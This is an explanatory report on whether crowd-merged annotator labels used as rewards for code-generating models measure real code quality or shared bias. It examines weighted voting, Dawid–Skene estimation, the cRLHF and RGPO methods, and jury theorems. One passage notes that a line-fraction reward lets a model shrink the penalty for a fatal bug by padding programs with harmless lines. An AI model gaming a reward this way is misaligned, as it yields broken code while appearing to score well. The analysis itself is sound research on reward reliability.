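# Whether crowd feedback on code reflects real quality or shared annotator bias in RLHF

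## What is being asked, and what would count as code quality?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people, score highly. The people who label, rate or compare the outputs are called annotators. Because annotators make mistakes, developers often ask several of them to judge the same output and merge their answers into one consensus label. When a model learns to write code from these labels, it matters a lot whether they reflect how good the code is or only what the annotators have in common. Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, trained code models on merged labels of this kind and left that question open.

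Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example of code that is easy to misjudge. The task is to return the values that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's answer, with the variables renamed, was:

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = list(set(a) & set(b))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function finds the shared values and sorts them, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set and back, and a Python set does not keep its elements in order. For [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the function correctly returns [2, 3], but for [6, 8, 1] compared with itself, it returns [8, 1, 6]. The benchmark's own tests did not detect this fault. It is easy to miss because the standard version of Python places small whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by eight, so 1 to 7 come out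 in ascending order, but 8 comes out first.

Suppose five annotators read this function and four wrongly mark it correct, making the consensus label wrong. The same four-to-one vote could have either of two causes. The four may have slipped for separate reasons, such as misreading the task or being tired, in which case five other people would probably have caught the fault. Or all four may have seen the call to sort and not thought about what a set does to the order afterwards. Fifty more annotators from the same pool would then mostly approve the function too. Separate slips are random error, which is independent between annotators and tends to cancel in a merged label. Shared bias is a tendency common to many annotators that pushes their labels the same wrong way, and adding annotators does not cancel it.

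### From judgement to reward

The usual recipe for RLHF comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors after a screening test. They wrote example answers, and a language model learned to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer by giving each answer a single score, called the reward. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

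If more than one annotator judges an output, someone has to merge the judgements, by majority rule or in some other way, before training on them. Short descriptions of RLHF tend to skip this step, but Coyne (2026) includes it in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Wong and Tan's method, cRLHF, focuses mainly on this step and uses the merged labels on code directly as the reward, without a reward model.

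Once the labels have become a number, the program's real behaviour no longer affects training. If annotators approve a faulty `common`, the update makes similar programs more likely, just as it would if `common` were correct.

The InstructGPT results show how hard it is to detect shared annotator bias from annotators' preferences alone. Contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their preferences were both the training target and the main measure of success. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of particular individuals, but a taste common to both groups would give the same result. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns a model to the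 stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves. One can defend preference as the right measure for a chat assistant, but whether a sorting function works doesn't depend on what the group prefers.

### The parts of code quality

People want more from code than correct output. The international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC (2023), divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics, each with its own subdivisions. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a guide to that standard, defines functional suitability, for example, as the degree to which a product meets "stated and implied needs", and performance efficiency as performance relative to the resources used. The standard covers whole products, but annotators usually see shorter pieces of code. Five parts of quality matter most for these shorter pieces, and code quality here means those five together.

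| Part of code quality | What it asks | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Does the program do what its specification asks on every valid input? | A proof that it does, or one input on which it fails |
| Security | Can an attacker misuse it? | For many known flaws, a working attack |
| Efficiency | How much time and memory does it need? | Measurement on a given machine and given inputs |
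| Readability | How easily can a person follow it? | Depends on the reader and the conventions the reader knows |
| Ease of maintenance | How easily can someone change it later? | Depends on which changes the future brings |

Researchers disagree about which code preferences can be checked objectively. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, put correctness, security and "code smells" (patterns that hint at poor design) among the preferences with an objectively verifiable best answer, and efficiency, complexity and conciseness among those without one. They exclude efficiency because a faster solution may always exist undiscovered. But an annotator usually only has to say which of two programs is faster, and that has a definite answer once the machine and the inputs are fixed. Efficiency therefore counts as verifiable for the purpose of checking annotators.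 Code smells are more doubtful, because a tool can detect them only after somebody has listed the patterns to avoid, and that list is a convention.

Even functional correctness is less clear-cut than the table suggests. A specification can leave open which inputs are valid or what should happen when something goes wrong, and Liu and colleagues found such gaps in the task descriptions of common benchmarks. Two annotators can then disagree about a program without either having made a mistake. The reference solutions can also be wrong. In HumanEval, the benchmark that contains the sorting task, Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of them, or 11%. One was a date checker that rejected 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) supplemented runs of projects' tests with manual inspection of 212 code changes and concluded that a high pass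 rate did not guarantee correctness. Still, once the specification is settled, a claim that a program is correct is either true or false, and one failing input is enough to disprove it.

Disagreements about readability are much harder to settle. In a 2010 study, Buse and Weimer deliberately left the term undefined to capture people's own intuitions. They reported, in a passage collected in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), that people agree significantly on what readable code looks like "but not to an overwhelming extent". *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) collected 123 pairs of opposed descriptions from interviews with Java developers. The developers wanted code that balances being informative with being concise, and having structure with being simple. The right balance depends on the code's purpose. A comment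 on every line helps a student but clutters the screen for a maintainer. Splitting code into many small modules may be worthwhile in a library that hundreds of projects share, but wasted effort in a script that someone will run once.

How much judges agree also depends on who they are. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) found mostly moderate to good agreement among developers with similar backgrounds, all regular contributors to a specific codebase. Even these developers showed no significant agreement on the visual balance of the code on the screen. In earlier studies, annotators' ratings had correlated at only about 0.5 with the average rating. The 2024 study suggests that shared background explains the difference, which seems plausible. But working on the same code may make people better judges of readability, or it may just teach them the same house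 style.

### Three readings of a consensus label

There are three things a consensus label on code might mean, and it helps to give each a name.

If crowd feedback reflects real quality, each annotator's label is a rough measure of how good the code is. Annotators make mistakes, but for unrelated reasons, so the combined label is closer to the truth than a typical single label. Approval by four out of five annotators is then decent evidence that the program works.

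On the shared-bias reading, the label measures the annotators' shared responses to surface cues and their shared blind spots. Surface cues are visible features, such as comments, length or layout, that can sway a judgement without changing what the program does. Blind spots are defects that most annotators do not think to look for.

Experts have blind spots too. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes one in binary search, a textbook method that finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding half the list. The usual code computes the middle position as (low + high) / 2. If the sum of the two positions exceeds the largest value an ordinary integer can hold, it wraps round to a negative number and the search fails. Jon Bentley proved and tested a version with this bug before publishing it in *Programming Pearls*, and the bug escaped notice for two decades. Bloch's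 own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years until it broke somebody's program. The bug only appears when a list has roughly a billion items or more, which nobody expected in the 1980s. A panel of excellent programmers, however large, would very probably have approved the code unanimously.

The open-standard reading concerns the parts of quality that have no single right answer. Bias is a departure from a standard, so the word has no definite meaning where nobody has set one. Annotators who reward heavy commenting are biased if the code is for senior engineers who want it terse, but accurate if it is for a beginners' course. Google uses an internal rule to decide whose standard counts: a developer is "granted readability" in a programming language once reviewers are satisfied that the developer knows its style and best practices.

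Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play in RLHF, which differ in whose standard applies. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers don't have time to review. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, so that their decision stands because of who they are. Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is a sensible check when they stand in for the designers or report on facts, because there is a fixed target to converge on. It is not a suitable check when annotators represent a population, because their disagreement is part of what the designers wanted to learn. A code-labelling project that asks only for "good" code may get a mixture of these roles, with one annotator looking for bugs, another guessing what the company prefers and a third giving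 their own preference.

For the checkable parts of quality, the same annotators' feedback can partly reflect real quality and partly reflect shared bias. Suppose a large panel judges 100 programs, of which 60 are correct and 40 are not. Of the faulty programs, 30 contain errors that any given annotator overlooks now and then, and 10 contain an error, like the one in `common`, that nearly everyone in the pool overlooks. The panel will approve the 60 correct programs, catch the 30 and pass the 10, so 90 of its 100 labels are right. But its false approval rate, the share of incorrect programs it judges to be correct, is 10 in 40, or 25%. If 10 programs had the ordinary errors and 30 had the kind nearly everyone overlooks, the rate would be 75%, though the votes would look just as unanimous.

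The question is how much of a consensus label reflects code quality and how much reflects shared bias, and how this varies by type of defect and by annotator. The agreement rate alone cannot answer it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) uses measurement theory to distinguish reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it is correct. Agreement is some evidence of reliability but little evidence of validity, because annotators can apply the same flawed assumption or misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. The paper also separates error, ambiguity and subjectivity as sources of trouble. This matters for code because training annotators to remember how sets behave may fix an error, but it will not settle how many comments a program should have.

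In late 2026 the measurement is both more needed and harder to make, because models now complete much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR scores a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's original chart showed the length of task that leading models can complete doubling every four months, and that the November update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the first set. The exact lengths are uncertain. ErnestScribbler calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon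 trend* (2026) that a systematic error in the human timings could shift METR's estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling rate hardly changed. Whatever the exact lengths, nobody can read a program of many thousands of lines as closely as an annotator can read `common` in a minute.

Automatic checks can take over some of the judging. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where machines can verify the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America also reports. As developers hand more of the verifiable work to machines, human labels will increasingly concern readability, design and fitness for purpose, where it is hardest to tell shared taste from sound judgement.

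## How are many annotators' labels turned into one reward, and did it help?

The simplest way to merge labels is a majority vote, in which each annotator's label counts once and the more common label wins. It requires no information about the annotators, but it also ignores any that is available. For example, two beginners who guess the same way outvote an engineer with twenty years of Python experience.

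### Giving better annotators more weight

Decision theory gives a rule for how much more the engineer's vote should count. Suppose annotators choose between two labels that are equally likely beforehand, and make their mistakes independently. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, show that the group is then most likely to be right if each vote is weighted in proportion to log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that annotator's chance of being right. Statisticians call this quantity the log-odds, or logit, of p. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits the rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush.

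With natural logarithms, an annotator who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, one who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. One annotator at 90% therefore outweighs five at 60%. At 50% the weight is zero, because the labels are no better than coin tosses. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the annotator's label counts as evidence for the opposite label.

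The rule assumes p is known, but a project has to estimate it. One way is to include honeypot questions, whose correct answers the project already knows, and use the share an annotator gets right as the estimate. The weights then reflect actual accuracy, at least on the kinds of mistake the honeypots contain. The estimates are rough unless there are many honeypots. For an annotator who gets 15 out of 19 right, or 79%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 92%. The corresponding weights run from 0.3 to 2.4, so a few lucky answers can multiply an annotator's influence.

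Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to do without known answers. Their problem was patient records, where several doctors may have noted the same fact differently and nobody can look up the true one. Their model gives each annotator a table of error rates, with a separate row for each true answer. For code, one row would hold how often the annotator approves correct programs, and the other how often the annotator approves faulty ones. The method then goes back and forth between the labels and the error rates:

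1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out each annotator's error rates and how common each label is.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This procedure is known as expectation-maximisation, or EM. It looks for the error rates that make the observed labels most probable.

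Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example of step 3. There are two categories: category 1 covers 20% of the items and category 2 the other 80%. Two annotators put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2, so a majority vote picks category 1. But the first two often mistake category 2 for category 1, in 40% and 30% of cases. The third makes the opposite mistake only 10% of the time. To compare the two possibilities, multiply how common each category is by the chance that it would produce exactly these three labels:

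- Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- Category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Category 1 accounts for 0.00975 of the total of 0.08655, so its probability is 0.11 and the majority is probably wrong. This is partly because category 1 is rare. If the two categories were equally common, the probability of category 1 would be 0.34.

Keeping a separate error rate for each true answer also deals with careless annotators. Someone who approves 90% of programs whether or not they work has no influence on the result, because their approval is equally likely either way. Someone who always gives the wrong answer is as useful as someone who is always right. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies" if too many annotators are always wrong.

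Dawid and Skene's model can beat majority vote, but it is not always the better choice. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case where most of the crowd are spammers, who answer without regard to the question. Majority vote never converges on the truth in this case, no matter how many labels are collected, while Dawid and Skene's method converges exponentially fast. But majority vote is more robust when the model's assumptions are false. One of those assumptions is that annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed. The method recovers the hidden label that best explains which annotators agreed, and that label can be a mistake most of them share.

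### How cRLHF turns line labels into a reward

Wong and Tan ask annotators to judge a program line by line instead of as a whole. A label of +1 means that the line is correct, and −1 means that it is wrong. The method then goes through these steps:

1. Give every line a prior probability of 1/2 of being correct.
2. Multiply each annotator's label by the logit of that annotator's reliability, and add up the results.
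3. Convert the sum back into a probability with the inverse logit, 1 / (1 + exp(−sum)).
4. Count the line as correct if the probability is above 0.5.
5. Divide the number of correct lines by the number of all lines. This fraction, s, is the reward for the program.
6. Train the model on the rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model.

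Steps 2 to 4 are the log-odds rule again. Suppose three annotators with reliabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 judge a line, and the first and third call it correct.

| Annotator's reliability | Logit | Label | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.41 | correct (+1) | +0.41 |
| 0.8 | +1.39 | wrong (−1) | −1.39 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | correct (+1) | −0.85 |

The contributions add up to −1.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.14. A majority vote would accept the line, but cRLHF rejects it. The third annotator's vote counts in reverse, so their label of "correct" lowers the estimated probability that the line is correct. This is appropriate if the annotator really is wrong 70% of the time. If the 0.3 is a bad estimate, the method counts good evidence in the wrong direction.

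cRLHF is simpler than Dawid and Skene's model in two ways, and both matter for code. The prior is fixed at 1/2 instead of estimated from the data. Wong and Tan justify this by saying that annotators have only two options, but two options needn't be equally likely, and most lines in a generated program are probably fine. With a prior of 0.9, the same three labels would give a probability of 0.59, and the line would pass.

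The other simplification is that each annotator has a single reliability, which applies equally to correct and faulty lines. If 90% of the lines are correct, an annotator who marks every line correct without reading it is right 90% of the time. cRLHF would give this annotator a weight of 2.2, more than anyone in the table, while Dawid and Skene's model would give the same annotator no influence. A crowd with several such annotators would tend to approve faulty lines.

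Even if every line label is right, the reward is a poor measure of whether the program works. A 20-line program with one fatal mistake gets 19/20, or 0.95, although it may fail on every input. In the four-line `common` function, an equally fatal mistake lowers the reward to 0.75. A model can therefore reduce the penalty for a mistake by adding harmless lines. Some faults are missing code, so annotators have no line to mark. If a function crashes on an empty list because the programmer forgot to check for one, every existing line may look correct.

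### What the reliabilities come to measure

The weights are only as good as the reliabilities. Wong and Tan update an annotator's reliability after each answer with this formula:

logit(p*) = logit(p) + λμ logit(p̄)

Here p is the old reliability and p* the new one. The step size λ is 1 in the experiment. The sign μ is +1 if the annotator's label matches the accepted answer and −1 otherwise, and p̄ is the probability that the accepted answer is right.

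On a honeypot question, the accepted answer is certain, so p̄ is 1 and its logit is infinite. A single answer would then set an annotator's estimated accuracy to 1 if right or 0 if wrong, so any working version has to cap p̄. A cap of 0.99 does not help much. Each right answer adds 4.6 to the logit and each wrong one subtracts 4.6, so the total change depends only on the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. An annotator who starts at 0.5 and gets 10 of 19 honeypots right ends up at 0.99, and one who gets 9 right ends up at 0.01. Both are close to guessing, and dividing right answers by questions would give 0.53 and 0.47.

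The reliabilities may have changed more gradually in the actual experiment, since an illustration in the paper shows them changing by 0.1 at a time, which the formula would not produce.

After the honeypots there is no known answer to compare with, so p̄ becomes the crowd's own posterior, the probability produced by merging the labels. From then on, an annotator's reliability rises when they agree with the crowd and falls when they disagree. Suppose the crowd wrongly accepts a line with p̄ = 0.9, and one annotator with a reliability of 0.80 correctly objects. That annotator's logit drops from 1.39 to −0.81, which lowers their reliability to about 0.31. An annotator who also started at 0.80 but accepted the line rises to 0.97.

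A single correct objection has pushed the dissenter's reliability below 0.5, so their next vote counts in reverse. A larger wrong majority makes this worse. If five annotators at 0.80 judge the last line of `common` and four approve it, the posterior is 0.985. The one who noticed the fault falls to about 0.06, and the other four rise above 0.99. If the same kind of fault recurs, the crowd will approve it with more confidence. Honeypots initially tie the reliabilities to the truth, but with steps this large, a few ordinary questions are enough to override them.

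Wong and Tan also set out the choice of weights as an optimisation problem. Write wᵢ for the logit of annotator i's reliability and εᵢ for that annotator's label. The problem is to choose the weights that minimise

log(1 + exp(−Σεᵢwᵢ)) + γΣ|wᵢ|

The second part is an L1 penalty, which keeps the weights small, with its strength set by the constant γ. The expression uses the labels and the weights but no known correct answer. The first part is smallest when merging the labels gives a highly confident verdict that the line is correct. Minimising it raises the weights of annotators who called the line correct and lowers the weights of those who called it wrong, whether or not the line is actually correct.

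When the optimisation is solved exactly for a single line, the best weights make the merged probability equal to 1 − γ for any γ below 1/2, regardless of how anyone voted. With γ = 0.1, a line that everyone approves gets 0.9, and so does a line that everyone rejects, because the rejecting annotators receive negative weights. For the weights to reflect reliability, the objective would need to multiply each label by the correct answer, which a honeypot could supply. This flaw probably did not affect the experiment, since Wong and Tan say they calculated the students' reliabilities with the Bayesian method and suggest the optimisation as a way to choose starting values.

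### What the experiment found

The annotators were ten students, who did the work as part of their coursework. Wong and Tan chose them by their earlier marks to cover a range from beginner to expert. For each model, the students judged programs written for 15 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The paper gives the number of programs per problem as ten in one place and four in another, so each model had between 60 and 150 programs to learn from. The first 19 questions were honeypots, so they could not detect students who became tired or careless later.

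The 17 models all had openly available weights and ranged from 160 million to 15 billion parameters. Each learned only from labels on its own programs. Doing without a reward model saves work here, but it means cRLHF can only reward programs that people have already judged. A reward model can score any number of new programs.

Wong and Tan used HumanEval and MBPP, another benchmark of short Python problems, to test the models before and after training. Each model wrote 100 programs per problem. From these they estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all of a problem's tests. Unlike in the InstructGPT study, the final score comes from running code and does not depend on annotators' judgments, which is a strength of Wong and Tan's study.

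The gains were small. These are the results for HumanEval:

| Measure | Models that rose | Models that fell | Unchanged | Mean gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 0.2 |
| pass@10 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| pass@100 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1.2 |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so one problem is worth 0.6 points. A gain of 0.2 points at pass@1 means that about 30 more of each model's 16,400 programs passed. On MBPP the mean gains were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 points.

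If training had no effect, and each score that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur by chance about 23% of the time, so it is weak evidence of any effect. The 10 to 2 split at pass@100 is stronger evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

But a reward that tracked correctness should make the typical program better, which would raise pass@1 and not just pass@100. StarCoder2-3B, for example, rose from 43.3% to 50.0% at pass@100 while falling from 20.2% to 19.4% at pass@1. It solved 11 more problems at least once in 100 attempts, but its typical program got slightly worse. That can happen when a model's programs become more varied.

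One model also strongly affects the averages. InCoder-6B rose from 7.0% to 8.6% at pass@1 on HumanEval and from 7.0% to 8.7% on MBPP, which is more than half of the net gain across all 17 models on each benchmark. Wong and Tan note that InCoder may need a prefix in the prompt that tells it which language to write, but they used the same plain setup for every model, so it probably started at a disadvantage. Training on any set of programming problems might have taught it what sort of output to produce, even if the labels were meaningless.

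To rule out random variation, Wong and Tan grouped the models by size and found average gains in every group. Grouping does not answer the question, because it gives no idea of how much the scores would change if they trained the same model again. Four comparisons would have made the results much more informative:

- **Majority vote.** Training on the same labels, merged by simple majority, would show whether the reliability weights added anything.
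- **Shuffled labels.** Training on the same programs with the rewards handed out at random would show whether it mattered what the annotators said.
- **A reward from tests.** Scoring the same programs by running them would show how much a model could gain from so few examples if the reward were accurate.
- **Repeated runs.** Training each model several times would show how large a difference chance alone can make.

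An even easier check would have required no training. Wong and Tan had set the correct answers for the programs in advance, so they could have compared the consensus labels with those answers and reported the false approval rate. The paper gives no figure for the labels' accuracy.

Without these comparisons, the small gain has several possible explanations. The labels could have tracked real quality, with only a few dozen programs per model to learn from. The students, who did this as coursework and may have learned from the same teachers, could also have all overlooked the same faults while getting most of their other labels right. Or the labels might have had no influence, and the gain came from practice with the format and luck. Wong and Tan acknowledge that they had little feedback to work with and that feedback can introduce errors. In their data, training on the merged labels did no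 great damage to most models, but so little training could hardly have done so anyway.

### Favouring the items on which annotators agree

A more recent paper from the machine learning conference ICML, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), uses the same idea to train general chat assistants. Its starting point is that common training methods treat a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a unanimous one. The paper proposes a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

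In RGPO, each annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and either prefers one or calls it a tie. A version of Dawid and Skene's model then estimates the true label for each pair and a table of error rates for each annotator. An annotator's reliability is their chance of labeling a pair correctly, averaged over the three possible true labels. RGPO discards the pairs it estimates to be ties.

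It then weights each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. The weight is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With the paper's default setting, an evenly split pair gets a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous pair 0.88. Huang and colleagues say in their lay summary that this focuses the model on examples where people strongly agree. That makes sense if disagreement is mostly noise, but if annotators share a bias, the pairs where it affects all of them will get some of the highest weights.

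The paper tests RGPO as an addition to DPO, SimPO and IPO, three existing methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The comparison runs counted every annotator's vote equally. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs labelled by 227 annotators, some of them experts. The part of HelpSteer2 that records disagreement has 11,824 pairs but doesn't identify the annotators, so they used the position of each label in the record as a stand-in. This gave them six "annotators", each of whom may be a mixture of many people. They used only the helpfulness ratings from both datasets.

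RGPO usually helped. With DPO on MultiPref, Llama's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest improvement on that dataset was for Qwen with SimPO, from 69.1% to 85.4% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Some scores fell, such as that of Qwen with DPO on MultiPref, which dropped from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard. Some of the gains also only recovered losses from training. SimPO training on HelpSteer2 lowered Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.6% before any training to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back up to 25.6%.

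All these scores are win rates. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 open-ended instructions and Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user queries, and on both a language model judges whether the new model's answer is better than an older GPT-4 model's. Huang and colleagues did not check any outcome against a known truth, including whether the estimated preferences were right or whether annotators with high reliability scores were more accurate. They say the "true preference" in their model is a statistical summary and is not meant to force one objectively correct answer. In their introduction, they also distinguish code from the problem they are working on, because code usually does have objectively correct answers. The better win rates are evidence that RGPO produces answers a language model rates higher, but they don't show whether weighting by reliability would help a model write working programs.

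The paper's breakdown suggests that weighting by agreement helped less than the method's name implies. When Huang and colleagues kept the weighting but removed the reliability estimates, Llama with DPO scored 42.5% on Arena-Hard, lower than plain DPO at 43.7%. When they kept the estimates and removed the weighting, it scored 45.4%. Most of the benefit came from estimating the preferences, but that step also removed a lot of data, since the share of MultiPref pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%. For comparison, Huang and colleagues tried dropping the labels that annotators had marked as uncertain, which scored 45.2%. That filter removed only about 4% of the labels, so it is unclear how much of RGPO's advantage comes from judging annotators well and how much from discarding more close calls.

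A related method, *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to checking the reliabilities. It also estimates them with EM, but gives a label more weight if the model being trained assigns it a higher probability. Cao and colleagues tested the estimates by adding increasing amounts of artificial noise to copies of a dataset, and found that the estimated reliabilities closely matched the real ones. However, the test used GPT-4o's labels as the truth, so it shows that the method can measure agreement with GPT-4o. They also prove that the method recovers the true reliabilities under ideal conditions, including that the model's preferences already match the true ones. They warn that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

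*ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Dawid and Skene's model on code against correct answers, though without human annotators. The aim was to help language models correct their own programs. Commonly, the model writes a simple reference program whose outputs serve as tests, but that program may be wrong too. Dong and colleagues had a model write several reference programs for each problem, ran them all on up to about a thousand random inputs, and recorded which programs gave the most common output on each. They then used Dawid and Skene's model, with the programs as annotators, to estimate how reliable each program was. With GPT-5.2 on 182 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, correct code received misleading feedback an average of 14.0 times, down from 113.2 with an earlier method.

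This large improvement shows that reliability estimates can be useful for code. The method still assumes that the programs err independently given each input's hidden state. Dong and colleagues note that several programs may share a systematic mistake, and their model allows the minority to be right. But their labels come from running the programs on many inputs, while an annotator in cRLHF reads a line once and has to imagine what it will do.

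## When does agreement between annotators mean they are right?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a large group of mediocre judges can be almost certain to reach the right verdict. His jury theorem assumes that the judges are equally accurate, that each is right more than half the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. Under these conditions, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. The more tosses, the likelier it is that most are right.

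The theorem needs a right answer that exists before anyone votes, so it can apply to functional correctness but not necessarily to readability.

### A bug that most people miss

If nine annotators judge programs independently and each is right 70% of the time, at least five of them will be right on about 90% of the programs.

Now suppose that half of the programs are correct, 30% have visible bugs, and 20% have a hidden bug like the one in `common`. Each annotator judges the correct programs and the visible bugs with 85% accuracy, but catches a hidden bug only 10% of the time. Average accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 70%, but the majority does much worse:

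| Annotators | Majority right, if all programs are equally hard | Majority right, if 20% have a hidden bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.6% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 80.0% |

Adding annotators never raises the last column above 80%. A majority of nine correctly judges 99.4% of the programs without a hidden bug and misjudges nearly all the others. A single annotator catches one in ten hidden bugs, but the majority catches only about one in a thousand because it outvotes the few who notice. At least one of the nine objects to 61% of the programs with a hidden bug, but rejecting every program that draws an objection would not work either, since 77% of the correct programs also draw at least one.

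Annotators don't meet the independence condition, even if they never speak to each other. When one of them misjudges a program, the program is more likely to have a hidden bug, so the next annotator is more likely to misjudge it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think that people who don't influence each other vote independently. They may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same noisy room. Code annotators may also have read the same unclear task description, or taken the same course that never covered how sets behave.

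*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* describes a 2026 case in which three AI models agreed on a wrong answer. Each separately had to decide whether a US budget bill would count as cutting at least $800 billion from Medicaid. Their sources put the cuts at about $625 billion in the House version, with the Senate version adding more than $200 billion. All three models found these figures and recognized that the total would probably pass the threshold, but they still answered wrongly because they required explicit confirmation that the bill had become law.

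Under a standard formula, averaging k judges whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ removes error as well as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores removes bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators, but reduces random noise to 29% of one person's. The average is therefore very stable but almost as biased as a single evaluator. In the hidden-bug example ρ is 0.43, so the nine annotators are equivalent to about two independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 2.3. The formula applies to averages of scores, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a measurement by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading AI judges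 also provided about as much independent information as two votes.

Later versions of the jury theorem allow for common causes by treating votes as independent once the relevant facts about a case are fixed. In the example, the relevant fact is whether the program has a hidden bug. But as the philosopher Franz Dietrich pointed out in 2008, fixing more facts to make independence believable also makes it more likely that some of them describe a misleading case, where most people are wrong. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the share of cases in which the facts point to the truth, plus half of those in which they point neither way. In the example, that is 80%.

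### Why reliability weights do not help

Suppose the project measures reliability with honeypot questions that contain only visible bugs. Each annotator scores 0.85, so all the weights are equal. The weighted vote is then a majority vote and fails on the same programs.

The weights do change how confident the result looks. With a reliability of 0.85, each vote has a weight of 1.73. If eight annotators approve a program and one objects, the sum is 7 × 1.73 = 12.1, which cRLHF's formula converts to a probability of 0.999995 that the program is correct. The true probability can be worked out from how often each kind of program gets exactly this vote:

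- Correct program: 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.184
- Visible bug: 0.3 × 0.000002, which is negligible
- Hidden bug: 0.2 × 0.387 = 0.077

The probability that the program is correct is therefore 0.184 / 0.261, or about 70%. After a unanimous vote to approve, it is even lower, at 60%, because the annotators approve 90% of the programs with a hidden bug but only 85% of the correct ones. Programs with a hidden bug are therefore more likely to be approved unanimously.

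Better honeypots only partly solve this. If 20% of the honeypots have hidden bugs, as the real programs do, each annotator's measured reliability is 0.70, and the 8-to-1 vote gives a probability of 0.997 instead of 0.999995. But a single number per annotator can't represent someone who is good at catching one kind of bug and bad at catching another. The project would have to estimate accuracy separately for each kind, which requires knowing what the kinds are.

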